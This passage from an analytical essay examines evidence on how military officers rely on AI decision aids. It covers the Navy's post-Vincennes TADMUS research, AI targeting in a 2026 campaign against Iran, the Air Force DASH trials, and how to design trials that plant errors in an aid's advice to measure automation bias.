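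Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, traced the programme to the Vincennes shootdown and the 1987 attack on the USS Stark. The Stark's captain held fire because he did not believe that an approaching Iraqi aircraft was a threat, and members of his crew died. A display that simply made officers more cautious could prevent another mistaken shootdown but cause another failure to fire on a real threat. The researchers therefore had to help officers tell threats from harmless aircraft, which is harder than making them more or less willing to fire.

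Officers worked through simulated encounters in coastal waters, where unidentified aircraft approached and there was too little time to resolve every doubt. An officer with complete data would use about twelve pieces of information to judge an aircraft, and few of them are decisive. For example, officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but Iran Air 655 was between those altitudes when the missiles hit it.

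The first experiments used existing equipment to find out what went wrong. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, concluded that this equipment did not serve experienced officers well. Most of the recorded errors were failures to act, such as not taking defensive measures or not following the rules of engagement. Officers also overlooked aircraft that needed their attention. These results were surprising because the programme began partly in response to a crew that had fired too readily. Training based on the Vincennes alone might have taught officers to hold back, even though in the simulator they more often did too little.

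In a Navy study from this period, Barnett, Perrin and Walrath tested whether naval personnel with training and experience in air defence showed well-known biases while performing their normal duties. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that the results strongly supported the existence of several, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A bias found in civilian laboratories therefore also appeared among experienced military personnel. This makes the investigators' account of the Vincennes more credible but does not prove it correct.

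The TADMUS team then built a prototype display with six parts, each aimed at a particular difficulty:

| Part of the display | What it gave the officer |
|---|---|
| Track summary | Current speed, course, altitude and range, with clear labels |
| Track history | A graph of how these had changed over time |
| Response manager | The earliest and latest moment for each defensive action |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a threat, and the assumptions behind each view |
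| Comparison to normal values | How well the aircraft fitted the pattern of a threat or a harmless flight |
| Priority list and alerts | Which aircraft needed attention first |

The track history would have shown the Vincennes officers a line rising steadily from take-off, so they would not have needed to remember earlier readings or ask a colleague whether the aircraft was climbing. The basis for assessment addressed scenario fulfilment more directly. An officer who believed that an aircraft was attacking would see the evidence for and against this side by side, and would have to accept certain assumptions to keep believing it.

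The designers mostly avoided displays that tell an officer what to do without giving reasons. Officers who tried earlier versions had asked for access to the raw data before deciding to fire, and the designers provided it.

Hutchins and colleagues report that the prototype significantly improved the performance of experienced officers, who also liked having information at hand that they would otherwise have had to request from a colleague. This is better evidence than most armed forces have about their own decision aids, because the study tested the intended users on their own task. The result still calls for caution because the team that evaluated the display had also designed it, and the officers knew that no missile was coming. Hutchins and colleagues also acknowledge that in extreme cases there is no clear right or wrong decision, so a good score may mean that an officer took the expected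 steps without necessarily judging the aircraft correctly.

TADMUS also studied how to train teams. A related experiment found that training strategies significantly changed how teams performed, but reached no firm conclusion about whether the level of stress did. This is a reason to doubt that the role of stress on the Vincennes is settled. Either stress matters less than the investigators supposed, or a simulator cannot produce enough of it. After about seven years of research, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned a final phase that would combine the displays with team training (*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*). Testing the two together made sense, because on the Vincennes the altitude was hard to see from the captain's seat and nobody challenged the person who was reporting it wrongly.

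The Navy could not establish a rate or a cause from the accident, but used it to decide what to study. It could then show many officers the same ambiguous aircraft, vary the display, and count correct decisions as well as mistakes.

### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The first official account of the Vincennes shootdown was badly wrong, which is a reason for caution about early accounts of a recent war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially announced that the aircraft had been diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor. He was passing on what the crew believed, but Fogarty's investigation showed that the aircraft had been climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor.

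The United States used AI extensively in its 2026 war against Iran. Its main targeting tool was reportedly the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and combines data from many sources to help people identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing reporting by Manson, write that US Central Command used it to bring information to senior commanders within minutes, a task that had once taken hours or days. They describe such software as key to US attacks on thousands of targets in a short time. Earlier, about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

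American forces reportedly struck 1,000 targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. Comparing that rate with the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described in Gaza could be badly misleading, because people may have spent much longer than 86 seconds checking each target. Ten people reviewing targets in parallel around the clock would have had more than 14 minutes for each, and if planners had chosen most of the targets before the war, they could have spent days on each. The number of strikes measures how fast the force attacked, but it doesn't by itself show how carefully anyone checked the targets, how many the software suggested or how often it was wrong.

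A deadly strike on a school in Minab has added to concern about AI targeting. The use of Maven in the campaign does not show that AI selected the school, because an outdated map, a mistaken coordinate or a weapon that missed could each have caused the strike without AI. Software could also have repeated an old database error and made it look like a new finding. To attribute the strike to over-reliance on AI, investigators would have to show that a system recommended the building or described it wrongly, and that somebody accepted this despite having better evidence or a fair chance to find it. Showing that a person approved the strike would not rule out a software error, because that person may have been following a wrong recommendation.

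Witnesses made a similar point at a congressional hearing in September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The concern is reasonable, and the Tornado accident is an example of it. But a warning about what could happen cannot show how often American officers accepted bad recommendations in Iran.

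The Pentagon may not know how AI affects its users. In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported scant evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring those effects or taking steps to keep users' judgment sharp. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat said that, because of the pace and urgency, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". The official also said pressure grows after about two weeks, when a force has worked through its initial target list and commanders start demanding more. If so, reliance on AI on the opening day may be a poor guide to reliance later in a campaign, when officers have to judge new targets quickly.

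This testimony is suggestive but weak, because it comes from one unnamed former official, whose "maybe" leaves open that some monitoring existed. The research cited in the article on how chatbots weaken people's scrutiny is largely civilian, so it may not apply to targeting officers.

Companies that supply the software may know even less about its use. An official at Anthropic, whose models American planners were using, told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using its tools. The company learned only afterwards that planners had used them for a raid into Venezuela in January. The former military official guessed that AI companies had one or two people on site to help users, if any. A company in that position cannot tell a force how accurate its model is on that force's targets.

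### The records that would measure reliance

The Vincennes had recorded both the aircraft's altitude and the operators' actions, so Fogarty could show that the crew were mistaken. To learn about reliance on AI from the war with Iran, researchers would need similar records of ordinary targeting decisions, including those that led to no strike.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Every recommendation and the version of the software that made it, including rejected ones | How many wrong recommendations people had the chance to catch |
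| The officer's own judgment before seeing the recommendation | Whether the software changed it |
| The evidence the officer opened, and for how long | Whether anyone checked the recommendation |
| Orders, limits on civilian deaths and the number of targets waiting | How free the officer was to refuse or take more time |
| Hours since sleep and the state of data links | Whether reliance changed with conditions |
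| Later evidence about what was at the target | Which recommendations were right |

With the first and last of these, analysts could calculate how often officers accepted wrong recommendations and how often they rejected right ones. The others would help explain why. For example, if officers accepted more wrong recommendations in the third week than in the first, analysts couldn't tell without records of workload and sleep whether the officers had come to trust the software too much, were exhausted or had orders to find more targets.

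The officer's judgment before seeing the recommendation would be the easiest record to lose. Once officers have seen a recommendation, they may sincerely remember having thought the same all along, as the Vincennes operators remembered an altitude that the airliner reached only after the missile hit. Asking for a first judgment on every target would slow the work, but asking on a random sample would be enough to measure how recommendations change officers' judgments.

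Reliable evidence of what was at each target is the hardest to obtain. A force can study images and reports after a strike, but it may be reluctant to conclude that it killed the wrong people. When an officer rejects a recommendation, there is no strike to examine, and the person or building may never come up again. Analysts could use later intelligence to review a random sample of accepted and rejected targets, without knowing what the officer had decided. If they review only the strikes that cause an outcry, they will miss every target that officers rejected, rightly or wrongly.

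## The US Air Force's DASH trials of human-machine teams

A military can collect records like these in peacetime. Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run short trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). A human-machine team is one or more people and an automated system working on a shared task. In the trials, battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, solve simulated problems with and without AI tools.

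After the third round, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made. This is good evidence that software can plan quickly and well in a simulation. It is much weaker evidence about human-machine teams, because the Air Force gave no viability figure for people and software working together.

### How the trials work

The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each DASH trial in 2025 tested tools for one of those 13 decisions. DASH 1 covered what to do about an object or unit, such as striking or resupplying it. DASH 2 covered which weapon to use against a target. DASH 3 covered courses of action, which are plans offered to a commander as options. These plans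 add the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance that the main attack needs.

Each trial lasts two weeks. In DASH 2, six companies and a team of military programmers watched crews work without AI, then wrote tools to help them. Crews tried the tools in 45-minute simulations, often with the developers beside them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The final demonstrations compared people working with and without the tools. In DASH 1, which had a simpler design, US and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. British personnel joined for DASH 3.

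### What the Air Force has reported

| Round | Task | Figures from officials and participants |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Choose an action | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions, software errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, 30 times more options, accuracy on par with people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 for people; 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
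| Combined trial, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One officer's estimate of five or six tasks in the time of one |
| DASH, July 2026 | Problems with changing rules of engagement | No speed or viability figures |

The DASH 1 figures come from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the DASH 2 figures from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and the DASH 3 figures from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). Henley works in public affairs for the wing that hosts the trials. The Air Force appears to have published no technical report on any round. Two months after the combined trial, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, still described the analysis as "ongoing" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force,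 Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

Without a report, even the speed figures are hard to reconcile. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on Ohlund's team, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that in DASH 2 the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. On those figures, the software was 120 times faster per set of options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that it was 400 times faster per option. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster, and an airman who took part put the time without AI at about 10 minutes, not 16. The official release claimed 30 times more options, but Claude's figures give about three times as many. These people may have been describing different runs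 or measuring different things.

### Speed, number of options and quality

In all the estimates, the software was much faster at producing options, but someone still has to check an option before acting on it. I assume here that the check takes two minutes, and I use Claude's figures for the rest.

| What the crew does with ten options | Total time | Compared with 16 minutes unaided |
|---|---|---|
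| Accepts the first without checking | 8 seconds | 120 times faster |
| Checks only the first | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 7.5 times faster |
| Checks all ten | 20 minutes 8 seconds | About a quarter longer |

A crew therefore gets most of the advertised speed only if it checks very little. Two of the companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. Nobody can read that many, so a crew had to rely on the software's ranking as well as on the top-ranked options themselves.

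Extra options are useful if they include something better than the crew would have found. A participant in DASH 2 said that battle managers tend to think of aircraft first, when a satellite might do the job without putting an aircrew at risk. But extra options do not by themselves make a bad choice less likely. About 70% of one company's recommendations in DASH 2 were valid, so a crew that picked one at random would have had about a 30% chance of a bad plan, whether it had ten options or 300.

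Claude acknowledged that some of the DASH 2 options were not viable. In his example, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor, which homes in on heat, without allowing for cloud. The weapon would suit the target on a clear day, so an officer who compared only the weapon and the target would see nothing wrong. Breaking Defense pointed out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

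The Air Force wants better decisions as well as faster ones. A 2026 solicitation reproduced by FedOps (2026) defines decision advantage as consistently making "better, timelier decisions than the adversary". In AFRL's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025), Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team before Ohlund, claimed that DASH 1 had shown improvement in both quality and speed. But he said that the software's errors were "on par with human error". The crews found more valid solutions, which is valuable, but the share of their decisions that were wrong did not necessarily fall.

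### Where 97% and 48% came from

The DASH 3 comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Choosing the best tool after scoring makes it look better than it is. Suppose seven tools each had an 85% chance of producing a viable plan, and judges scored 30 plans from each. The top score would average about 93% through luck alone. Such luck cannot explain the 49-point gap in DASH 3, and an air force can reasonably buy the best tool and ignore the rest. But it should first test that tool again on new problems and find out how well its best crew did.

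Ohlund gave several more reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people "outside of their comfort zone", giving them an hour to solve problems that involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare as well as aircraft. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the trial was unclassified, the crews also had to use approximate data instead of the real figures they knew.

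People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of how well various missiles and jammers worked. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered it. The company with the 97% score had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. Some of the gap may therefore reflect memory and preparation more than tactical judgment, and a searchable version of the briefing might have raised the human score considerably. Battle managers would probably also have done better with familiar aircraft and their own data, but a real war would present unfamiliar problems too.

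The score also depends on who judged which plans were viable. The Air Force's public accounts do not identify the judges or indicate whether they knew which plans came from software. Judges who knew might have favoured a tool they wanted to succeed, or marked its plans down, as the Israeli personnel did with intelligence from AI. If they scored plans against the briefing, a program that had memorised the briefing would have had an advantage, but its higher score would be weak evidence of how its plans would fare against an enemy.

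Judges can avoid the first problem by grading plans without knowing their source. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) compares its own validation of planning software to a Turing test. It also describes a US Army trial in which one team of eight officers planned by hand and another used decision aids. The experimenters asked whether the aids would make plans more formulaic and easier for an enemy to predict, and saw no evidence of a "cookbook approach". With only one team using each method, they could easily have missed it. Predictability matters in war, and a viable plan can still be predictable.

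DASH 3 was also a poor test of the weakness Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. Ohlund reported that the organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. But choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day is a different kind of error, because the weapon is real and the mistake is to overlook the cloud. A high score in DASH 3 is therefore little reason to think that the tools had stopped making that mistake.

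### What the crews did with bad options

In its calls for proposals for DASH 2 and DASH 3, reproduced by BidNet Direct, the Air Force rightly asked how many decisions the human-machine team misses, how fast and accurate it is, and how confident the operator is in its solution. Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on performance, workload and teamwork. However, the error results that officials have published mostly compare software with people.

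The Air Force has not published how many bad options the crews saw, or how many they accepted. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This suggests that Nguyen was correcting them, which is what the Air Force wants. Nguyen also came to trust the tools more, as other participants reportedly did. Their trust may have been well founded, but the radiologists in the Dratsch study also had good reason for trust until the wrong suggestions began.

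The trials put crews under time pressure, and Ohlund wanted them to feel it. None of the public accounts mentions sleep loss, jamming of the crews' own tools, or failure injection (deliberately making an aid, sensor or link fail to see how people respond). Some problems concerned enemy signals, but planning against a jammer is different from working after jamming has disabled the planning software.

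The July 2026 round came closer to a test of stale advice. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the commander of the host squadron describes changing the rules of engagement during a run. If a tool kept recommending strikes that the new rules forbade, the crew's response would be good evidence of how people handle outdated advice. The Air Force has not published how crews responded to such changes.

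### The case for quick trials

Supporters of DASH can fairly argue that a slow, tightly controlled experiment would have missed much of what they learned. The participants are serving battle managers doing a version of their own job, unlike those in most studies of automation bias. Keeping the trials unclassified let allies and several companies take part without months of security approval. Developers found faults while they could still fix them, and Ohlund reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised one company's validity from 70% to more than 90%. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron in 2025, wants the Air Force to use the results to decide what to ask for, instead of simply buying what a company offers.

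This is a good argument for using DASH to decide what to build. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who devised the list of 52 decisions, was modest about the science: "We're not professional scientists, but we're trying to exercise the scientific method." But a demonstration can help developers without proving that their tools improve decisions in war.

The combined trial in May 2026 did not separate the effect of the tool from the effect of practice. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time. During that week the team had practised and the developers had improved the software, partly on the team's advice. Another run without the tool in the second week would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. DASH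 1 had a similar weakness, since the crew used AI only in the second scenario. Practice is unlikely to account for a fivefold or sevenfold gain, but it could hide a small loss in accuracy.

Linking tools also compounds their errors. If three linked tools are each right 97% of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, the final plan is sound 91% of the time. Across all 13 battle-management decisions, that falls to 67%. People could prevent much of that loss by catching errors along the way, so the Air Force needs to know how often they do.

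### Whether crews would improve on the best tool

In the civilian research that Vaccaro and colleagues synthesized in 2024, people working with an AI that was better than they were tended to do worse than the AI alone. The same may be true of battle managers, since the best DASH 3 tool did far better than the crews on the published score. To show whether it is, the Air Force would need to publish a third score, for crews using that tool on the same problems.

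The answer may depend on what a crew does after rejecting a plan. Suppose the software produces 100 plans, of which 97 are viable, and the crew rejects two of the three bad plans but also ten viable ones.

| What the crew does | Viable plans out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Makes every plan itself | 48 |
| Accepts every machine plan | 97 |
| Replaces the 12 rejected plans with its own | 93 |
| Replaces the 12 rejected plans with new machine plans | 99 |

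In the third row, the crew does worse than the software, as civilian research would predict, though far better than it would without the software. Even a crew that caught every bad plan would do worse than the software if it replaced more than about three good plans with its own. In the last row, the same crew with the same judgment does better than the software, because rejecting a good plan by mistake does very little harm when another good one is available within seconds. Generating alternatives quickly could therefore help a cautious crew more than it helps a crew that accepts the first answer.

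The last row assumes that a new plan is unlikely to share the old one's fault. If the software has no information about cloud, it may propose another infrared weapon, and the crew will have to choose a weapon without its help. The DASH crews had learned to choose weapons unaided before they saw the tools. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund expects people to move from helping build each decision to choosing among options a computer has sorted and ranked. Battle managers who train mainly in the second role may be less able to spot the wrong weapon or find the right one themselves.

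## How armed forces can produce better evidence

Neither the published DASH results nor the West Point survey shows how often tired operators follow wrong advice. No single study is likely to give a force all the evidence it needs, so a force can start with cheap studies and move towards realistic ones, using each to decide what to test next.

### From a survey to a war

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
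|---|---|---|
| Repeat a civilian study with service members | Whether rested service members respond differently from civilians | How they respond when tired or afraid |
| Add one stressor at a time in a simulator | How much that stressor changes their responses | What several stressors do together, or what real danger does |
| Use the aid in a field exercise | Whether problems appear with real teams, real equipment and an opponent who adapts | Which condition caused a problem, or its exact rate |
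| Log real use | How often people accept and reject advice in war | Why they do so and, in many cases, whether the advice was right |

Repeating a civilian study takes a few weeks and little money. To avoid doubts like those about the West Point comparison, researchers should test military and civilian participants from the same country in the same month, and check that both groups can do the task. The results would provide the separate rates for novices and trained users required for Pearl and Bareinboim's reweighting formula.

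In a simulator, researchers can keep the task the same and change only the hours since sleep, so any difference beyond chance comes from the lost sleep. In an exercise, the opposing force can adapt, unlike the scripted attack in the Arizona State experiments, but researchers lose that control because many things change at once. Few units take part, so if one battalion exercises tired and another rested, the study compares only two units, however many soldiers each contains.

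Logs of real use have the same weakness, because the busiest units may also be the most tired. A force issuing a new aid can reduce the problem by choosing at random which units receive it first. For a few months, it can then compare similar units with and without the aid.

Evidence from a later step can also lead back to an earlier one. The Vincennes shootdown, for example, led to the TADMUS simulations. Not every decision needs all four steps. A survey may justify a lesson on automation bias, but issuing a targeting aid calls for at least a simulator trial under the conditions in which soldiers will use it.

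### One trial in detail

Suppose an army has an aid that labels vehicles in drone images as hostile or friendly. The army wants to know whether the aid still helps operators who have been awake for a day and have a poor data link. It recruits 276 trained operators and assigns them at random.

| Group | Link intact | Link degraded |
|---|---|---|
| With the aid, rested | 46 | 46 |
| With the aid, awake for 24 hours | 46 | 46 |
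| Without the aid, rested | 23 | 23 |
| Without the aid, awake for 24 hours | 23 | 23 |

Each operator judges 50 images. On the degraded link, the images arrive late and with parts missing. The aid gives correct advice on 45 images and wrong advice on five, in an order the researchers set in advance. The researchers use the same proportion on both links because, if the advice were also worse on the degraded link, they could not tell whether extra mistakes came from the advice or from the operators.

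The trial needs to score both the share of wrong advice that operators follow and the share of right advice that they reject. Both scores depend on the operator's final answer, which avoids the scoring problem in the West Point study.

The group without the aid shows how many of these mistakes operators would have made anyway. Suppose the results on the five images with wrong advice are as follows.

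| Operators who gave the wrong answer | Rested | Awake for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With the aid's wrong advice | 8% | 16% |
| Without the aid | 5% | 12% |
| **Difference** | **3 points** | **4 points** |

The sleepless operators were mostly worse at reading the images, but the army might conclude from the first row alone that they relied on the aid twice as much. With the unaided group, the army can also test whether a tired operator does better with the aid than without it, which the Navy's sonar study could not do.

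The researchers can measure omission errors by adding a few images in which the aid fails to label a hostile vehicle. They can end with a block with the aid switched off, to measure how participants perform when they return to working manually. They should write down all the scoring rules before anyone sees the data, and should report attacks on friendly vehicles separately from missed enemies, because an army may not consider them equally serious.

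### How many people the trial needs

In the invented example of the force awake for thirty hours, the force lost its advantage over civilians once the share of wrong advice its trained users followed rose from 8% to a little over 17%. A rise to 16% would matter because it is close to that point, and the army can calculate how many people it needs to test to detect a rise of that size.

By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. They also want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of wrong-advice trials needed in each of the two conditions is then

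$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The rates p₁ and p₂ are 0.08 and 0.16. The term in square brackets represents how much the results vary by chance, and equals 0.0736 + 0.1344 = 0.208. The denominator is the square of the difference between the rates, 0.0064. The formula therefore gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.208 ÷ 0.0064, or about 255 trials.

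This formula assumes that every trial is independent, but each operator completes five. A trusting operator may follow wrong advice several times and a suspicious one may never follow it, so a second answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from someone new. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the number of trials must be multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8. That makes about 460 trials, or 92 people with five trials each.

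In the trial, 92 rested and 92 sleepless operators use the aid. Of these 184 operators, 92 have an intact link and 92 have a degraded one, so the army can study the effects of both sleep loss and a degraded link without needing more operators than it would to study one.

To test whether sleep loss and a poor link together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, the army would need about four times as many aided operators, or 736, even if the extra harm were as large as eight percentage points. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 8% to 12%, would take about 316 people in each condition.

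It is easier to measure how often people reject correct advice, because each person supplies 45 trials. After the same correction, 92 people provide the equivalent of about 420 independent trials, which is more than enough to detect a rise in the rejection rate from 20% to 30%.

### Why researchers must plant errors

If the real aid is wrong 2% of the time, an operator who judges 50 images will see one wrong label on average, and more than a third of operators will see none. The 92 people in each condition would produce only about 92 trials with a wrong label, and even 255 independent trials of this kind would barely be enough.

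Researchers therefore have to plant errors, a form of failure injection. They can use real mistakes from the aid's records so that the planted errors look natural. They must also decide how many errors to show each person.

| Wrong labels per person | People needed per condition | Images each person judges if the aid is 98% right | Images if it is 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 50 | 10 |
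| 5 | 92 | 250 | 50 |
| 10 | 72 | 500 | 100 |
| 20 | 62 | 1,000 | 200 |

Planting five errors in 50 images makes the aid 90% accurate, and operators may trust it less than they would trust the real one. Many of the Australian cadets lost trust after a single mistake. Researchers can begin with a long run of correct advice and analyse the first error separately, but each person provides only one observation for that analysis. With 92 people per condition, it would have 80% power only for a rise from 8% to about 23%. An army interested mainly in the first error needs 255 people per condition, with one planted error each.

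Estimates of how the aid will perform in service must also use its real error rate, not the planted one. Suppose sleepless operators follow 16% of wrong advice and reject 10% of right advice. If the real aid is 98% accurate, then over 1,000 images they will make about three mistakes by following its advice and 98 by rejecting it. A course that stopped operators from following wrong advice, but raised their rejection of right advice to 11%, would prevent those three mistakes and cause about ten new ones. The course could still be worthwhile if the three were far more serious, but it would look like a complete success on a test that measured only automation bias.

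### A simulator study of pilots and uncrewed aircraft

One recent experiment has several features of this design. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 pilots with military experience and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Participants flew against enemy air defences while using a tablet to direct four uncrewed aircraft.

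Each mission contained five possible targets, some of them decoys. The system combined sensor data from the aircraft into a confidence score for each target. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could open each aircraft's readings to check the score. After they acted, a message showed whether they had been right. They also rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout the mission.

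| Recommendations in the mission | Average trust |
|---|---|
| All five right, or three right and then two wrong | 3.82 |
| All five wrong, or three wrong and then two right | 2.37 |

Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust, and that later changes did not significantly alter it. If so, an enemy could benefit from letting an aid build a good record before using it to deceive. But the mission that began well had three correct recommendations and the one that began badly had only two, and the last two recommendations had little time to affect the average trust rating. A better test would give every mission the same number of correct recommendations and change only their order. The paper's design table and text also give different sequences for two of the missions, and the trust ratings make sense only with the sequences in the text.

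The participants' running trust ratings did not significantly predict how accurately they identified targets or how often they followed recommendations. Their trust scores on a questionnaire after each mission did predict both (correlations of 0.41 and 0.48). A more accurate system would raise both trust and performance, so these correlations do not show that trust improved performance.

The study provides little evidence on whether pilots respond differently from civilians. It reports how often people followed recommendations in each mission, but not separately for pilots and novices. The pilots were also 17 years older on average. About half of the recommendations were wrong, so the participants had good reason to be suspicious. The experimenters also lost much of the data from wrist sensors because of the simulator's metal shell and their own mistakes.

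CAE, the training and simulation company that employs Scielzo and Lin, paid for the experiment and built the tablet interface. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but someone outside CAE should repeat the experiment with more pilots before a force designs a cockpit based on them.

### Fear, consent and small specialist groups

Researchers cannot ethically make soldiers believe they are about to die, but they can add a decision aid to frightening training that forces already run, such as survival school or shooting practice against opponents who fire back. The aid would add no danger. Each participant should use it in a calm session too, so that researchers can compare the two conditions. The survival-school study of false memories lacked this comparison.

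Such training is still much less frightening than combat, but testing both mild and stronger threats would show whether reliance changes as fear increases. When an army reports the result, it should say that the tests do not show whether the trend continues in battle.

Consent is harder to protect in a hierarchy. A private whose commander asks for volunteers may not feel free to refuse, and an officer may fear that a poor score will affect promotion. Someone outside the chain of command should recruit participants, let them withdraw privately and keep their scores from their superiors. If researchers plant errors in the aid's output, they can tell participants beforehand that it will sometimes be wrong, without saying when, and explain the errors afterwards.

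Some specialist groups have fewer than 276 members. If each operator does the task once rested and once sleepless, the comparison needs about 41 people instead of 184, because it no longer has to allow for differences between people. This assumes that a person's answers are as consistent between sessions as within one. However, someone who catches an error in the first session may be more careful in the second. Having half the operators start rested and half start sleepless balances this effect but does not remove it. The Berlin researchers avoided the problem by showing each student only one wrong diagnosis, but this made their evidence much weaker.

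Allies with the same equipment could also pool their operators for trials. This would work best if they used the same images and scoring rules from the start, because combining different trials afterwards would introduce many of the differences that make civilian studies hard to apply to military settings.

### Secrecy and the interests of sponsors

A force may have to hide its aid's accuracy from enemies, but it can still publish useful evidence, as the Navy did with its sonar study. Researchers can also test a replica, as the Israeli team did. Some results should probably stay secret, because an enemy who learned that operators rarely question a "friendly" label would know to pose as friendly. In those cases, independent reviewers with security clearance should examine the data.

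The company that makes an aid and the officers who chose it both want it to do well, so an independent team should run the test used to decide whether to issue it. Designers can still run useful early tests of their own systems, as the TADMUS team did. The independent team should choose the planted errors and keep them secret from the vendor, who might otherwise correct those particular cases and leave similar ones unchanged. The contract should let the team report a bad result without permission from the vendor or the sponsor.

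### When the model changes after the test

A vendor may replace a model before a careful trial is finished, and even a more accurate replacement can make the team perform worse. Suppose the old version is wrong on 40 of every 1,000 images, and operators follow 8% of those errors, or about three. The new version is wrong on only 20, but its errors are harder to spot, so operators follow 20% of them, or four.

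An army can test each update without repeating the whole trial by keeping several thousand images with known answers and running the new version on them. If the new version makes the same kinds of error less often, the army can combine the new error rates with what it already knows about how operators respond to each kind. If the new version makes unfamiliar errors, the army can run a smaller trial that tests operators on those alone. This works only if the stored images resemble the ones operators see in service, so the army has to keep adding recent ones.

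A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 partly illustrates why a force should prepare for such changes. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, it concerned, among other topics, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Claude is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System. The dispute was about permitted uses, not a vendor changing a model after a test. But a disagreement over terms could also force an army to switch models at short notice, even if the old one had performed well.

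In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help a force learn when a retest is due, but the memorandum does not require the force to test the new version with the people who will use it.

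### What the rules cover

The main American rule on testing is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt. Its definition of failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming, spoofing and decoys. When a weapon's software changes, further tests must check that critical safety features have not degraded. Testing to this standard would involve much of the failure injection described here.

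However, the directive applies only to weapon systems, including those that use autonomy to identify targets or point them out to an operator. It would therefore probably cover a remote gun that labels objects for its gunner, but not separate software that sends a headquarters a list of targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this limit leaves out systems that already shape decisions to kill. Just Security adds that it is unclear how the directive's categories would apply to AI agents that propose courses of action.

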